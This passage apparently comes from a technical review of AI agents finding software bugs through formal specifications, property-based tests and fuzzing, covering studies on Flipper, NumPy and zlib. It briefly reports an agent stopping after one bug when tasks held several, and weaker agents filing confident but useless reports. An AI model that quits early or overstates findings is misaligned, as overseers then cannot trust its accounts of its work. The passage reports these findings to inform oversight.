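where R′ is the specification. Proving this is hard in general because there may be infinitely many outputs y, but here the output must be one of the strings in the list. A search of all lists with up to two one-letter strings would find the error. The repair is to require only that *some* position of the returned string come no later than every position of a longest string.

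A formal specification can also help find bugs without a proof. In *LLM2Alloy*, Rashid and Malik (2026) had GPT-4o write Alloy specifications for two Python libraries, once from the documentation and once from the source code, and then write tests from each specification. One library, Flipper, provides feature flags, which let developers switch features of their software on and off. According to its documentation, a unique name identifies each flag.

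In the specification based on the documentation, uniqueness of flag names was a condition to check, and GPT-4o turned it into a test that created two flags with the same name and expected an error. Flipper accepted the second flag, so the test failed. In the specification based on the code, uniqueness was an assumption, and none of the resulting tests checked it. GPT-4o also missed the problem in all three runs in which it wrote tests directly from the documentation, although those tests covered 68% of the code's branches.

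Rashid and Malik call this a genuine bug, but they had not yet reported it to Flipper's developers. The documentation requires unique names but does not specify what should happen when someone reuses one. If the second flag replaces the first, the names stay unique, and the developers may have intended this. The experiment covered only two libraries and an old model, and it did not use Alloy's analyser to search for counterexamples. It does suggest that writing requirements formally can lead a model to test a condition it would otherwise overlook.

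### Property-based tests by AI agents

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) used an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 to look for bugs in 100 popular Python packages. The agent read the code and documentation, proposed properties that the code was supposed to have, and tested them with Hypothesis. When a test failed, the agent had to decide whether the code or the test was wrong before reporting a bug.

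Maaz and colleagues' agent produced 984 bug reports. They had Claude score them all, then reviewed 50 drawn at random from the top 80%. They judged 56% of these to be valid bugs, and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting to the package's developers. Because the sample was small, the share of valid bugs could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%. The two reviewers often disagreed at first, which shows how hard it can be to tell whether something is a bug.

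Some of the bugs were in widely used software. NumPy, Python's main numerical library, has a function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution. These numbers should always be positive, but rounding errors sometimes made the function return negative ones. In a package for Amazon's cloud services, a function that should split a dictionary into consecutive pieces repeatedly returned the first piece. The researchers reported five bugs, and developers merged fixes for three, including these two.

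Another report concerned a function that calculates the date of Easter. The agent tested whether Easter always falls on a Sunday and found years in which it apparently didn't. The function can return dates in the older Julian calendar, but Python works out weekdays as if every date were in the modern calendar. The developers agreed this was confusing but said it was intended. The counterexample was real, but it refuted a property the function was never meant to have.

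Measuring how many bugs an agent misses requires planted faults. In the benchmark by Jing and colleagues, described earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 found 81% of the planted faults when the prompt told it to use Hypothesis and test the whole documented specification. When the prompt was an open-ended request to find untested behaviour and write a failing test, it stopped after exposing one bug, although the average task contained between three and four. If an agent reports one bug, an overseer should therefore check whether it kept looking for others.

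Different models missed different faults. Together, the eight models in the main comparison, each run with both prompts, reliably found 99.5% of the faults, almost 13 percentage points more than the best single combination of model and prompt. Using several models can therefore help, even though their errors are partly correlated.

Formalising existing code has also become a way to find bugs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate a software toolkit into Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions (faults that depend on the order in which parallel tasks run). Tolmach and Klaus consider the bugs real but warn that such a run doesn't establish that the code is correct. Any proofs cover only the model's translation of the code and the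 properties the model chose.

### The cost of false alarms

Maaz and colleagues' agent cost $5.56 in model fees per report, or about $10 per valid bug and $17 per bug worth reporting. These figures leave out the time people spend checking reports. If 32% of reports describe bugs worth reporting, a developer has to read about three to find one. At an hour per report, those three hours would cost much more than the $17 in model fees.

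Ranking the reports reduces this work. Claude scored them with a revised set of criteria and gave 21 full marks. Reviewers judged 18 of these valid, and 17 both valid and worth reporting. But a strict cutoff discards many real bugs. If 56% of the top 80% of reports are valid, that group contains about 440 valid bugs, compared with 18 among the reports with full marks.

Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* describes the same problem in security testing. In July 2026 the company used an OpenAI model to look for a dangerous class of bugs in the original C version of zlib. The model built its own fuzzing tools instead of reading the code, because the library had been reviewed so thoroughly that reading it seemed unlikely to be worth the effort. The model found several problems, which the company was still disclosing privately to the developers. The most productive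 test put zlib into valid states that arise only when the operating system can't accept data fast enough. Zlib's standard fuzzing setup in OSS-Fuzz didn't test those states.

Early on, the model also found a real but practically harmless crash, because a program would have to call zlib in an extraordinarily unlikely way to cause it. The model set the crash aside and continued. Trail of Bits reports that weaker models tend to escalate such cases, and that agents without strict rules produce many confident but useless reports. These often involve calls the library doesn't allow or errors it is supposed to return.

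Such rules serve as a precondition, because a crash is a bug in the library only if the program called the library in a permitted way. If the developers have never written down which calls they permit, someone has to decide that before an agent can tell a bug from misuse.
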